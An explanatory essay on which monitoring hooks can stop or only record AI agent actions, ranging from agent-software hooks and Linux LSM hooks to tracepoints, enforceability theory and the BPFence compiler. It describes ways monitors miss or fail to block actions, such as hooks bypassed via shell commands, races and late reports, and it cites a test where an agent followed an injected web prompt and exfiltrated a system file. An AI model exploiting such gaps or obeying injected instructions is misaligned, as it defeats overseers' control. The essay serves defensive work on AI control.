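# Can asynchronous observation hooks enforce control over AI agents, or only record them?

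## AI agents, system calls and the points where a monitor can watch

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to write code, sort files and send messages, often with nobody watching, so they attach monitors to the agents. A monitor can be a few lines of code, a second AI model or a person. It gets its information from hooks, which are points in a running system where extra code runs whenever a certain event occurs. At some hooks, the action waits for the monitor's answer. At others, the action goes ahead while the monitor gets a report, and it is much less clear that this kind of monitor controls anything.

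Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a project folder. The agent deletes an old file, then emails a list of customers to an address outside the company, perhaps because a note in the folder mentioned a contractor who wanted it. The company can restore the file from a backup in a few minutes, but nothing in its own systems can undo the email once it has reached someone else's mail server. Sending the email is an external effect, meaning one that leaves the system and cannot be reversed from inside it.

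### From the model's request to the kernel

The model produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, acts on that text. Each time Codex queries the model, the model returns either a final reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request for Codex to do something, such as list the files in a folder. Codex executes the request, adds the output to the model's input, and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before the user gets a reply.

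To delete the old file, the model writes a request to the shell tool, which runs typed commands. The agent software reads the request and starts a new process (a running program with its own memory) to execute the command. Processors keep ordinary programs from directly accessing the hardware or each other's memory, so the process has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. The processor switches into a privileged mode, and the kernel checks whether the process is allowed to delete the file. If so, the kernel deletes it and returns control to the process. Programs also need system calls to open a file, start another program or make a network connection, so one short instruction to an agent can lead to thousands of system calls.

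The agent may instead send the email through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Many agents get their mail tool this way. The agent software passes the request to the server, which sends the message. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks they can reach, but Bolin points out that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers. Those tools have to enforce their own limits. If the server runs on another firm's machine, the company's kernel handles only the connection to it, and the system calls that send the email happen on that machine.

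| Step | The deletion | The email | Where a hook can sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a tool call | A command to delete the file | A message with an address and an attachment | In the agent software, before it acts on the request |
| The agent software acts on the request | It starts a shell process | It passes the message to the mail tool | At the start of a process, or inside the mail tool |
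| A program makes system calls | It asks the kernel to delete the file | It asks the kernel to connect and send data | At the kernel's entry point, or deeper in the kernel |
| The kernel acts | The file disappears from the folder | The data leaves the machine | After the system call, or on the network |
| The result returns to the model | "Deleted" | "Sent" | In the agent software, after the tool call |

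For the kernel rows, the type of hook matters because only some Linux hooks can block a system call. Linux has several types, including small loadable programs that use the eBPF mechanism.

What a monitor can observe depends on where it sits. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that sets out to reorganise code, reads a web page containing malicious instructions, and plants a backdoor. A monitor in the agent software would record a tool call that ran a script successfully, and one in the operating system would record a shell writing to a file. Neither record is enough to distinguish the backdoor from ordinary work. Their tool, AgentSight, collects the agent's traffic with the model and the kernel's events, then matches them by which process started which, how close in time they occurred, and which file names or commands appear in both.

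A hook can also miss an action that takes another path. The first example in Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Claude models, is a hook that protects .env files, where programmers often keep passwords. It runs when the agent uses the tools for writing and editing files. Anthropic notes that the hook does not run if the agent writes to one of these files with a shell command, and that the developer needs a sandbox to prevent this.

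### Holding the action or reporting it

A blocking hook makes the action wait for the monitor's decision, which can stop it. An asynchronous hook reports an event without making the action wait.

People choose hooks that don't block mostly because blocking adds delay. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks when even starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work. A developer can also mark a tool, such as one that cancels a customer's order, as needing approval. The run then pauses until a person approves or rejects the call, so the person acts as a slow monitor behind a blocking hook.

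The word "asynchronous" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In programming languages such as Python, an asynchronous function can pause while the rest of the program does other work. Writing a function this way doesn't determine whether its caller waits for it to finish. An example in the Python documentation's *Coroutines and tasks* runs the same asynchronous function twice, once with a one-second delay and once with a two-second delay. The program takes three seconds when it awaits the first run and then the second, but two seconds when it starts both as background tasks.

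The same thing happens with hooks. The function that protects .env files is asynchronous in Python's sense, but it still blocks, because the agent waits for it, receives a refusal, and does not create the file. In the same guide, Anthropic gives another function that opens with the same keywords but starts a logging job in the background and immediately returns a marker that lets the agent software continue. This function cannot block anything, "since the agent has already moved on". Whether a hook can stop an action depends on whether the agent software waits for a decision, which the word "async" at the top of the hook does not show.

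Preventing an action means stopping it before it takes effect. Detecting it means noticing it while it runs or after it has finished, and recording it means keeping evidence of it, whether or not anyone ever looks at that evidence. For the deleted file, detection within the hour is almost as good as prevention, provided the backup works. Detection helps far less with the leaked customer list, because the company can warn its customers and shut the agent off but cannot undo the leak.

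Zheng and colleagues ran a test with a result much like the second case. They told an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, reading a system file that listed user accounts and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second model, which correctly judged the sequence to be an attack. AgentSight runs this analysis asynchronously because the second model is slow and expensive. The sequence already included sending the file, so AgentSight detected the attack but did not prevent it.

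Detecting one action late may still help to prevent the next. If a report of the deletion reaches someone who halts the agent before it gets to the email, an asynchronous hook on the first action has helped stop the second. But the agent does not wait for the report, the judgement or the halt, so nothing guarantees that all three will finish before its next step.

### Sandboxes and intrusion detection

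In the 1990s, operating-system researchers faced the choice between refusing a program's actions and only watching them, for ordinary programs they had reason to distrust. Their technique, system call interposition, places a monitor between a program and the kernel, where it sees the program's system calls and may decide whether to allow them. This position is useful because a program needs the kernel for nearly everything that matters outside its own memory. According to MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025), a monitor there also works without any change to the program, even when the program is malicious.

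Two papers from 1996 start from nearly the same premise but take different approaches. In *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996) worried that a malicious document downloaded from the web could take over the program a browser opened to display it. They assumed that a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is suitably restricted, and they built Janus, a sandbox that refuses any system call that no rule explicitly allows.

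Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, also reasoned that programs do damage through system calls, but they tried to detect intrusions from the pattern of those calls. They recorded a program's normal behaviour and noted which calls followed which within a short window. For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but a window of six calls gave a database of only about 1,500 entries. They then slid the same window over new recordings and counted the pairs of calls that were missing from the database. A recording of *L* calls, with a look-ahead of *k* calls, contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs to check. In their example, *k* is 3 and *L* is 8, which gives 18 pairs, and changing one call produced 4 mismatches, or 22%.

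The method detected several known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program by analyzing recordings after the fact, and the researchers took no action on the results. They hoped for a live version, but even that could flag a pair of calls only after seeing the later call, so at best it could halt a program partway through a suspicious sequence.

*Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel's 2003 account of rebuilding Janus, argues that passively watching a program is "in some ways more difficult" than sandboxing it, even though the watcher never has to decide anything in time. A sandbox can refuse calls that would make the program's other calls hard to interpret. It also need not guard against being overwhelmed, presumably because a program that has to wait for each answer cannot run ahead of the monitor. A passive watcher has to handle whatever the program does, at whatever rate. Garfinkel adds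 that the faults that let a program slip past a sandbox can also mislead an intrusion detector. I see no reason why this should be different when the program is acting for an AI agent.

### Three questions to put to any hook

A hook can prevent an action only if the action waits for the monitor's decision, the decision can block the action, and the action that runs is the one the monitor checked.

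One setting often determines whether the action waits for the hook. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default waits for hooks that run a command to finish. In Anthropic's example, a script inspects a delete command before it runs, finds that it would remove a whole directory, and returns a refusal. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If a developer sets the same hook to run in the background, the script can still return a refusal, but the refusal will have no effect.

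Making a program wait for a hook does not prevent an action if the hook runs after the action is complete. Goldberg and colleagues let each rule in their sandbox attach one function to run before a system call and another to run after it, just before the program regained control. The program waits for both, but only the first can stop the call. The second can inspect the outcome and update the sandbox's records. Agent software has the same arrangement for tool calls. A hook that runs after a tool call can make the agent wait and even replace the tool's output before the model reads it, which may well change what the agent does next, but if the call sent an email, the email has already gone out.

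The last question is the easiest to overlook. A monitor may be able to delay an action and refuse it, yet still approve something other than what happens. Garfinkel describes the general form of this fault, a check-to-use race, in which the monitor approves an operation that depends on some fact about the system, and the fact changes before the system carries out the operation. This can happen without malice. Suppose the monitor allows the agent to delete the old file because a backup exists, but a routine job clears out old backups between the approval and the deletion. The company then can't recover the file.

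Garfinkel's remedy for requests whose text might change was to copy the text into kernel memory before checking it. The monitor and the kernel then read the same text, and the program cannot change it in between. For the backup, the company would need something comparable, such as a lock that keeps the clearing job from touching the backup until the deletion has finished.

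## Which rules a monitor can enforce and which it can only check

A monitor cannot enforce every rule, even if its hook makes every action wait for approval and nothing changes between the check and the execution. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that the agent must eventually answer every customer. Computer scientists have worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. Their research goes back to an ideal monitor that a panel described for the US Air Force in 1972.

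### Anderson's reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's view that the new threat was a user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. Guards and locked doors do nothing against such a user, so the defence had to be in whatever part of the machine controls the execution of programs. The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a grid with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

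Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, it must run every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without the third, nobody can know whether it meets the other two.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But a program that needed input or output had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check switched off. If the operating system is counted as part of the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and people hired to break into the system had repeatedly succeeded. The hook on .env files that misses shell commands also fails the second requirement.

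The grid covers each access separately. A company that wants to keep its customer list private also has to consider the order of accesses, such as whether the agent may send an email ten minutes after reading the list.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules of this wider kind a monitor can enforce. His monitor observes each step a program is about to take, keeps a record of earlier steps, and can terminate the program. It has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Reference monitors and firewalls fit this description.

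A trace is the finite or infinite sequence of steps in one run. For the agent in the project folder, a trace might be reading a note, reading the customer list, deleting an old file and sending an email. Schneider worked out what form a rule about traces must take for such a monitor to enforce it.

The monitor must be able to judge a run from that run alone. The company's real aim is that no outgoing email reveals anything from the customer list. Whether an email does so depends on what the agent would have written if the list had been different, which is a fact about runs that never happened. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that implies there is no leak. "No outside email after reading the customer list" is such a rule. It also forbids harmless emails, but the trace shows whether the agent has obeyed it.

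Nor can the monitor let a forbidden stretch of behaviour pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program may stop at any moment. And if the monitor is going to reject a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. The rules that meet these demands are safety properties. Every violation of a safety property shows in a finite stretch of behaviour, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. In symbols, let σ be a trace, σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps, and τ any continuation. A rule is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it,

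there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ breaks the rule for every τ.

For the email rule, σ[..*i*] is the run up to and including the first forbidden email. Schneider's first worked example is almost the same rule, "No Send after FileRead", and he draws it as a machine with two states. It starts in "no file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", where any step is possible except sending a message. The monitor runs this machine alongside the program and feeds it each step the program is about to take. If the machine has no move for that step, the monitor terminates the program.

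The machine can prevent the violation only because it receives each step before it happens. If it received each step just afterward, it would still identify the forbidden email at the right step, but the trace would already contain the reading and the sending. By the definition above, no continuation could make that trace permitted. Terminating the program would only prevent further steps, so for this violation a monitor that is one step late is no better than one that is an hour late.

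A monitor that refuses a step can terminate the program, or it can report the refusal to the program and let it take a different step. Schneider finds that the second option does not change which rules the monitor can enforce. The same limit therefore applies to agent software that refuses a tool call and shows the model the reason.

Many useful rules are safety properties. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for the skills that agents use, has rules that permit an action only if a particular safeguard came first. Rules that something must happen eventually fall outside the class. Schneider's example is that no user should wait forever for a resource. However long the wait has been, it could end at the next step, so the monitor never has grounds to halt anything. It cannot report a violation either, because no finite history contains one. The rule about answering every customer eventually has the same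 defect, so a company that wants a monitor to check it will have to add a deadline.

### Monitors that hold back and insert actions

A monitor that can do more than halt a program seems likely to escape these limits. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor that receives the stream of actions a program attempts and outputs a stream of its own. An edit automaton can stop the program, suppress individual actions, and insert actions the program did not attempt. It can also delay an action by suppressing it and inserting it later.

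The main example is a market where anyone who takes *n* apples must pay for *n* apples, in either order. When a shopper takes the apples first, a monitor that can only halt may be wrong either way. If it allows the action, the shopper may never pay, and if it halts, it may be stopping someone who was about to pay. The edit automaton suppresses the taking and checks the next action. If that is the right payment, the automaton outputs both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and abandons the purchase.

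How much this adds depends on how strictly transparency is defined. Ligatti and his co-authors require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run which already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. On a strict reading of transparency, the monitor must output each action of such a run before it processes the next. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, an edit automaton under this restriction can enforce only safety properties, just like a monitor that can only halt the program. On a looser reading, the monitor may hold actions back as long as it eventually outputs them all. It can then enforce any rule about finite runs that a computer can check, by suppressing actions until the run so far obeys the rule and then releasing them.

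The strict reading usually fits an AI agent. Ligatti and colleagues recommend it for interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program can continue, and an agent's model normally chooses its next tool call after reading the result of the last one. If the monitor holds back a web search, the model has no result to read. The monitor could make up a result for some actions, but not for those that involve the outside world. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) quotes a later paper by the inventors of edit automata on this difficulty. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, see whether the program misuses it, and only then decide whether to send the email, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. Khoury and Hallé therefore treat the power of edit automata as an upper limit on what a real monitor can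 do.

The word "suppress" has two meanings in this same example, and both uses are correct. In the quoted passage, a monitor cannot suppress the sending of an email because it cannot fake the sending. Khoury and Hallé themselves list sending an email among the actions a monitor *can* suppress, because it can refuse to let the email go. Refusing is enough to enforce safety properties, and the extra power of edit automata comes from faking.

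Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves the corresponding result for agents that use tools. His gate allows or blocks each call before it takes irreversible effect, and must leave every compliant sequence of calls unchanged at each step. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, a strictly smaller class than an edit automaton can enforce. For example, an edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. The gate must immediately either allow the payment with no assurance of a confirmation or block a payment whose confirmation might have been the next step. Ray also shows that letting the gate substitute a different action does not enlarge the class of rules it can enforce. Real systems recover some of the lost power where they can hold effects back inside the machine,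 as a database does with an unfinished transaction.

### Controllable and observable events

Schneider and the inventors of edit automata mostly assume that a monitor can stop anything it sees, but Schneider knew of an exception, a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property because every violation shows in a finite stretch of behaviour. A monitor can detect the violation the moment the time runs out, but it cannot prevent it because it cannot stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit.

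*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this exception into a general theory. It divides events into controllable ones, which the monitor can stop before they take effect, and observable ones, which it can only see. If the next event would break the rule, the monitor terminates the system when the event is controllable, but only detects the violation when the event is observable, and the event goes ahead. The paper also describes this as an exchange of messages in which the system requests permission and waits for an answer before a controllable action, but only notifies the monitor of an observable one.

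An event is controllable if a blocking hook handles it and only observable if the hook is asynchronous. A developer who moves a hook on outgoing email into the background can therefore still record each email but can no longer use that hook to stop it from being sent.

Three sets are enough to state the condition for enforceability. *U* contains every trace that can occur in the system. *O* contains the observable events. *G* contains the permitted histories, meaning all finite beginnings of traces in *U* that obey the rule. The condition is

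(*G* · *O*) ∩ *U* ⊆ *G*

*G* · *O* is the set of all permitted histories with one observable event added at the end, and intersecting it with *U* removes those that cannot occur. Every history that remains must also be permitted, so an event the monitor cannot stop must never turn a permitted history into a violation.

The monitor cannot prevent an observable event, so it cannot enforce a rule that such an event can break. If the condition holds, only controllable events can break the rule, and the monitor can refuse each of them when it comes up. Basin and his co-authors prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when the rule meets this condition and three more modest ones. The rule must be a safety property among the traces in *U*, a computer must be able to tell whether a given history is permitted, and a system that has not yet done anything must count as obeying the rule.

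The paper illustrates the theory with two rules about time, in a system where the clock's ticks are observable. The first rule forbids any login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can stop neither the failure nor the clock, but it can enforce the rule by counting ticks after the failure and refusing logins until enough time has passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. Three ticks without a delivery are permitted, since the delivery may still come. A fourth tick violates the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick. It can therefore check this rule, detecting a missed delivery as soon as the fourth tick arrives, but it cannot enforce it.

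A third example is the rule that after any failure, the system must undo all its earlier steps in reverse order before it continues. A monitor could enforce this rule if it could refuse failures, but no one can forbid a failure. If a second failure occurs when the system has undone only half of its steps, it breaks the rule.

An engineer can test whether a monitor can enforce a rule before using it. If the rule is a diagram of states like Schneider's, with one possible move for each event, it is unenforceable if any reachable state allows a violation through an event the monitor can observe but not prevent. If a finite diagram allows several moves for the same event, a program can still do the test, though it may take very long in the worst case. Basin and his co-authors prove that for rules that need an unlimited stack to remember earlier steps, no program can give the right answer every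 time. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) presents a compiler, BPFence, that rejects rules whose violations the Linux kernel could only observe.

### One rule under three arrangements

Whether a monitor can enforce the rule "no outside email after reading the customer list" depends on which events it controls. This example assumes that the agent may read the list at any time and that an email may follow immediately.

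**The monitor can stop emails.** Reading the list never breaks the rule by itself, so reading only needs to be observable. Only sending an email can turn a permitted history into a violation, and sending is controllable, so the condition holds. The monitor notes when the agent reads the list and blocks every outside email from then on. An agent that never opens the list can send any number of emails, and one that opens it can still do any other work. The hook on reading cannot stop anything, but it helps prevent violations by supplying the history the monitor uses to decide whether to allow an email.

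**The monitor can stop the agent from reading the list but not from sending email.** This could happen if the mail tool runs on another firm's server and reports each message only after sending it. A history in which the agent has only read the list is permitted, but adding an email, which the monitor cannot stop, makes it a violation. The condition therefore fails, and the monitor cannot enforce the rule as written. It can enforce the stricter rule that the agent never reads the list, because adding an email to a history in which the agent hasn't read the list leaves it permitted.

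The stricter rule does protect the customers. Schneider notes that a monitor which enforces a stricter safety property also enforces any rule that property implies, but adds that the stricter property may forbid too much, since the strictest of all forbids every run. In this case the agent can no longer count the customers or correct a misspelt name, though neither job involves an email. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies the theory to European data protection law, separates rules that are merely enforceable from those that are "transparently enforceable", where the monitor interferes only if the rule would otherwise be broken. Refusing every reading enforces the email rule, but not transparently, because many of the refused readings would not have led to an email.

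The monitor cannot be more selective than this. Once it has allowed a single reading, whether the rule survives is up to the agent.

**The monitor can stop neither.** Starting from an empty history, the agent can do a reading and then send an email, and the monitor can't block either step. A stricter rule doesn't help, because even the strictest rule has to permit the empty history. The monitor can detect and report the violation when the email goes out. The rule is already broken by then, though the monitor may be able to stop the agent's later actions.

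In the last two cases, the company can also limit what the agent is able to do. If it removes the mail tool and cuts the agent's network connection before handing over the list, *U* no longer contains a trace in which an email follows a reading, and the rule holds without a monitor. Ligatti and colleagues give a similar example. A monitor that can only halt a program normally cannot enforce a rule that the program must close everything it opened before it exits, but it can if another tool has already inserted the closing step at every exit.

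### What the proofs take for granted

All these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant event. Basin and colleagues state this as a premise, and Schneider warns that meeting it can take a lot of work. His two-state machine stops a program from sending messages after it reads a file only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, and a program may have many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". If the hook covers the agent's mail tool but not a browser logged in to a webmail account, an email sent from the browser is not an observable event.

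The proofs also treat decisions as instantaneous. Basin and his co-authors require the monitor's computation to finish but set no limit on how long it takes, because in their model nothing else happens in the meantime. A blocking hook imitates this by making the action wait, but other programs and the clock keep running, so a slow monitor can itself cause a missed deadline.

Late reports can cause the rule to fail even in the first arrangement, where the monitor controls sending. Suppose an asynchronous hook reports that the agent has read the list, and the report takes two seconds to arrive. One second after the reading, the agent asks to send an email. The blocking hook holds the email and consults the monitor, which allows it because its record doesn't show the reading yet. The rule fails even though the developer had a working veto over every email. To prevent this, the developer can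 make the reading wait until the monitor has recorded it. The monitor must be able to delay the reading, but it doesn't need to be able to refuse it.

Enforcement also depends on whether the monitor can tell what an event is. It can easily establish that an agent opened a particular file, but some rules require judgment. Ray considers an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules. It must not send personal information to unapproved recipients, must not pay anyone more than a daily cap, and must send nothing after the user withdraws permission. A program can check the last two exactly, by adding up payments and remembering the withdrawal. The first requires a judge to decide whether a text contains personal information, and the judge will sometimes miss it and sometimes object to a harmless message. Ray's theorem about gates applies to this rule only if the judge is always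 right. The theorem also doesn't account for how a refusal affects the agent, which may rephrase the email and try again, giving the judge another chance to be wrong.

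## Linux kernel hooks: which can refuse an action and which only report it

To stop its agent from deleting a file, a company needs a Linux kernel hook that can refuse the system call. Many monitoring tools use hooks that cannot refuse calls. Some of these tools kill the offending process instead, but the file may still be deleted.

### Small programs inside the kernel

The monitoring tools in this section use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's code. An administrator attaches each program to a hook, and the kernel runs the program whenever execution reaches that hook. A fault inside the kernel can crash the whole machine, so a kernel component called the verifier checks each program before it loads. As Galletta explains, the verifier rejects programs that could access memory out of bounds or loop without limit, and programs that are too complex.

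eBPF programs keep their records in maps, which are tables in kernel memory that last from one run to the next. Programs on different hooks can share a map. One program can record that a process has read a certain file, and another can look this up when the same process tries to open a network connection.

A monitor in the kernel can therefore take earlier events into account, but it has to apply a simple rule quickly. An eBPF program can compare a file name with a list in less than a microsecond. It cannot delay a deletion for several seconds while a second AI model assesses whether the file matters. A company that wants that kind of assessment before the action needs a blocking hook elsewhere, such as in the agent software.

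### What each hook receives and what its answer can do

The kernel calls Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks just before it performs a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or starting a program. SELinux and AppArmor, two older systems for restricting programs on Linux, use the same hooks. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* gives the example of a process that asks for a socket, which it needs to use the network. The kernel first runs the eBPF program attached to the socket-creation hook. If the program returns 0, the kernel creates the socket, but if it returns an error code, the kernel does not, and the process gets an error.

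In the example from the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, a process tries to change the permissions on part of its memory. The eBPF program receives a description of that memory, the requested permissions, and the result from any program that ran earlier on the same hook. If an earlier program refused the change, this one passes on the refusal. Otherwise, it refuses if the memory belongs to the heap, where a process stores data it creates as it runs. According to a comment in the code, the program could write the event to a log instead, in which case it would only record the change, even though the hook allows it to refuse.

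The way a developer attaches the program also determines what its return value means. According to eBPF Docs, 0 usually allows the operation, but if the program applies only to one cgroup (a set of processes that Linux manages together), 0 refuses it and 1 allows it.

Tracepoints are fixed places in the kernel's code where its developers allow a function to be attached. The function receives whatever values the developers chose to pass. Desnoyers explains in *Using the Linux Kernel Tracepoints* that the function runs as part of the call in progress, and that the kernel then continues from the same place. The call waits for the function to finish, but the function cannot refuse the call.

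Some tracepoints run before an event occurs, although Galletta describes tracepoints as running afterward. Haesbaert, in the Elastic Security Labs article *Signaling from within*, mentions one at the start of the system call for opening a file. A monitor attached there can report the attempt before the file is opened but cannot refuse it.

Kprobes can attach to almost any instruction in the kernel. *Kernel Probes (Kprobes)*, by Keniston, Panchamukhi and Hiramatsu, describes how they work. The kernel copies the chosen instruction and replaces the original with a breakpoint. When a processor reaches the breakpoint, it saves its registers (which hold the values it is working with), runs the attached code, executes the copied instruction and continues. A return probe, a related type, runs when a kernel function finishes.

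Kprobes are meant for debugging and measuring performance, and some of their limits matter more in a security monitor. A return probe, for example, can track only a set number of calls at once and misses any beyond that. Keniston and colleagues say this is "not a disaster", which is reasonable for performance measurements, but Anderson's panel required a reference monitor to run every time. Kprobes also depend on the kernel's internal functions, which can change between versions. A kprobe might therefore not work on a different kernel, according to *Hook points* in the documentation for the monitoring tool Tetragon.

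| Hook | What the attached code receives | When it runs | What its answer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSM hook | Details of the operation and the previous program's answer | Before a sensitive operation completes | Refuse the operation |
| Tracepoint | Values chosen by the kernel's developers | At a fixed point, before or after the event | Nothing |
| Kprobe | The processor's registers | Before almost any chosen instruction | Usually nothing, but on some kernels it can replace certain functions |

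### BPFence: checking a rule against the available hooks

BPFence, Galletta's compiler, applies the theory of controllable and observable events to these hooks. A user writes a rule and chooses a response to violations. The compiler checks whether the kernel can carry out that response and, if so, turns the rule into eBPF programs.

An event is controllable if the machine has an LSM hook for it, and only observable if the monitor has to rely on a tracepoint or a kprobe. The same event can therefore be controllable on one machine and only observable on another. BPFence comes with definitions for 14 events, including reading a file, starting a program and connecting to a network address. Thirteen of them use LSM hooks, and BPFence watches the other, the clone system call that a process uses to copy itself, through a tracepoint.

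The compiler gives each rule a type that depends on how a violation could arise:

- *C*: a controllable event breaks the rule. BPFence can raise an alert, deny the action or kill the process.
- *O*: an observable event breaks the rule. BPFence can only raise an alert.
- *T*: a deadline passes. BPFence can only raise an alert.

The compiler rejects a rule if its type does not permit the response the user asks for. The types are ordered *C* ⊑ *O* ⊑ *T*, and a rule with several parts gets the rightmost of their types. For example, a rule that every file must be closed within five seconds has type *T* even if the kernel could refuse both the opening and the closing, because the monitor cannot stop time from passing. An eBPF program runs only when an event occurs, so BPFence also needs a program outside the kernel to check for expired deadlines.

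This check is stricter than the condition Basin and his co-authors proved, which requires only the events that can complete a violation to be controllable. Under that condition, a monitor could enforce the rule "no network connection after a process has copied itself", because it can refuse the connection. But BPFence also counts the type of the earlier event. Since copying is only observable, the whole rule gets type *O* and can only raise an alert. The compiler therefore rejects some rules the kernel could enforce, which is a safer mistake than accepting rules it could not enforce.

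#### One policy in detail

Galletta's main example is an attack that uses SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine. An attacker who has taken over a server might read an SSH private key, use it to connect to a second machine inside the company, and run a command there. Each step is ordinary by itself. The simpler Linux controls, AppArmor and seccomp (the kernel's built-in system call filter), cannot deal with the combination because they keep no record of earlier events. They can either block every connection to port 22, the usual port for SSH, or allow them all.

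The BPFence policy remembers two facts about each process. The first becomes true when the process reads a file in an SSH key folder. The second becomes true when the process connects to port 22 after reading a key. From then on, if the process tries to start another program, BPFence kills it. Let *K* be the reading of a key, *S* a connection to port 22, and *X* the start of a program. If "once" means "at this step or an earlier one", the rule is

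always ¬( once( once(*K*) ∧ *S* ) ∧ *X* )

The inner "once" makes the order matter, so a connection made before the process read the key does not count. All three events have LSM hooks, so the rule has type *C* and the compiler accepts the kill. If *X* had only a tracepoint, the compiler would reject the policy. The kernel could refuse the read or the connection, but the policy allows both because many legitimate programs do both.

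BPFence compiles the policy into three eBPF programs, one for each hook, which share a map. Galletta proves that the monitor behind these programs never reports a violation that did not happen and never misses one that did. The guarantee against missed violations holds only if every relevant event reaches the monitor and, for rules with deadlines, at least one event arrives after each deadline. The real programs also have fixed memory, so if the table of pending deadlines fills up, BPFence discards the least recently used entry and can then miss a violation.

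BPFence's loader fills in an LSM program's list of processes to watch before attaching the program to its hook. The program can refuse actions as soon as it is attached, so if the list came later, the program would briefly apply to every process on the machine.

#### The seven case studies

Galletta wrote policies for seven patterns of system calls, each taken from a documented attack or type of attack.

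| Case | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to a server | If a server program starts a shell, the shell may not run other programs, open connections or write configuration files | Kill |
| Exhausting the machine | A process may not copy itself more than 100 times in a second or open more than 50 connections in ten seconds | Alert |
| Separate containers | A container may not read from a more sensitive container or write to a less sensitive one | Deny |
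| Data theft | A process may not open a network connection after reading a sensitive file | Deny |
| SSH | The policy described above | Kill |
| Lasting access | After starting a shell, a process may not schedule jobs or write to the file that lists user accounts | Kill |
| Protected files | Only authorised programs may change certain files | Deny |

The policy on lasting access also raises an alert if a process leaves a file open for more than 30 seconds.

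Galletta tested each policy with one program that imitated the attack and another that did similar but legitimate work. BPFence gave the intended response to all seven attacks and let all seven legitimate programs finish, which confirms that the policies work as written. The tests give little evidence about false alarms, because a busy server runs far more varied work than one test program per policy. The policies address only what an attacker does after breaking in.

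The checks added little delay. On Galletta's laptop, each operation in a test that repeatedly opened and closed a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without a monitor. A policy with one prohibition added 240 nanoseconds, or 18%, and a policy with twenty added 295. Each remembered fact added about 19 nanoseconds more. Most of the delay came from working out the file's full path, and a process outside the policy's scope was delayed by 61 nanoseconds. A policy that combined the server and SSH cases reduced the throughput of a heavily loaded nginx web server by 5.5%, from about 155,800 requests per second to about 147,200.

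#### Attackers who know the policy

Galletta assumes an attacker who can run any code and make any system call but does not try to evade a known policy or attack the monitor. A policy that follows single processes, for example, could miss an attack spread across several processes. BPFence partly addresses this by passing a process's history to the processes it starts. It also identifies files by something more stable than their names, because one file can have several names. Galletta calls these measures a first step.

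An AI agent can get past such a policy without trying to. Agent software often starts a new process for each command. If the agent reads the customer list with one command and sends it somewhere with another, neither process has done both. Passing a process's history to its children does not help, because the agent software started both processes and neither is the parent of the other.

BPFence can instead apply a rule to a whole cgroup, such as the agent's container. The rule in the data theft case would then cover both commands. But if the agent software runs in the same container and reaches its model over the network, the rule would also block new connections to the model after the agent reads the list. The company would have to exempt the model's address, and the kernel still could not tell an outside email from other traffic to the mail server.

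### Falco and Tetragon

Falco and Tetragon, two widely used open-source tools, also monitor kernel events but differ in how they can respond to them. According to the project's own description, Falco checks a stream of system calls against rules and raises an alert when an event breaks one. It can forward the alert to other software, which may take action. Galletta notes that Falco observes system calls through tracepoints after the kernel has executed them, so the other software acts too late to stop the call that caused the alert.

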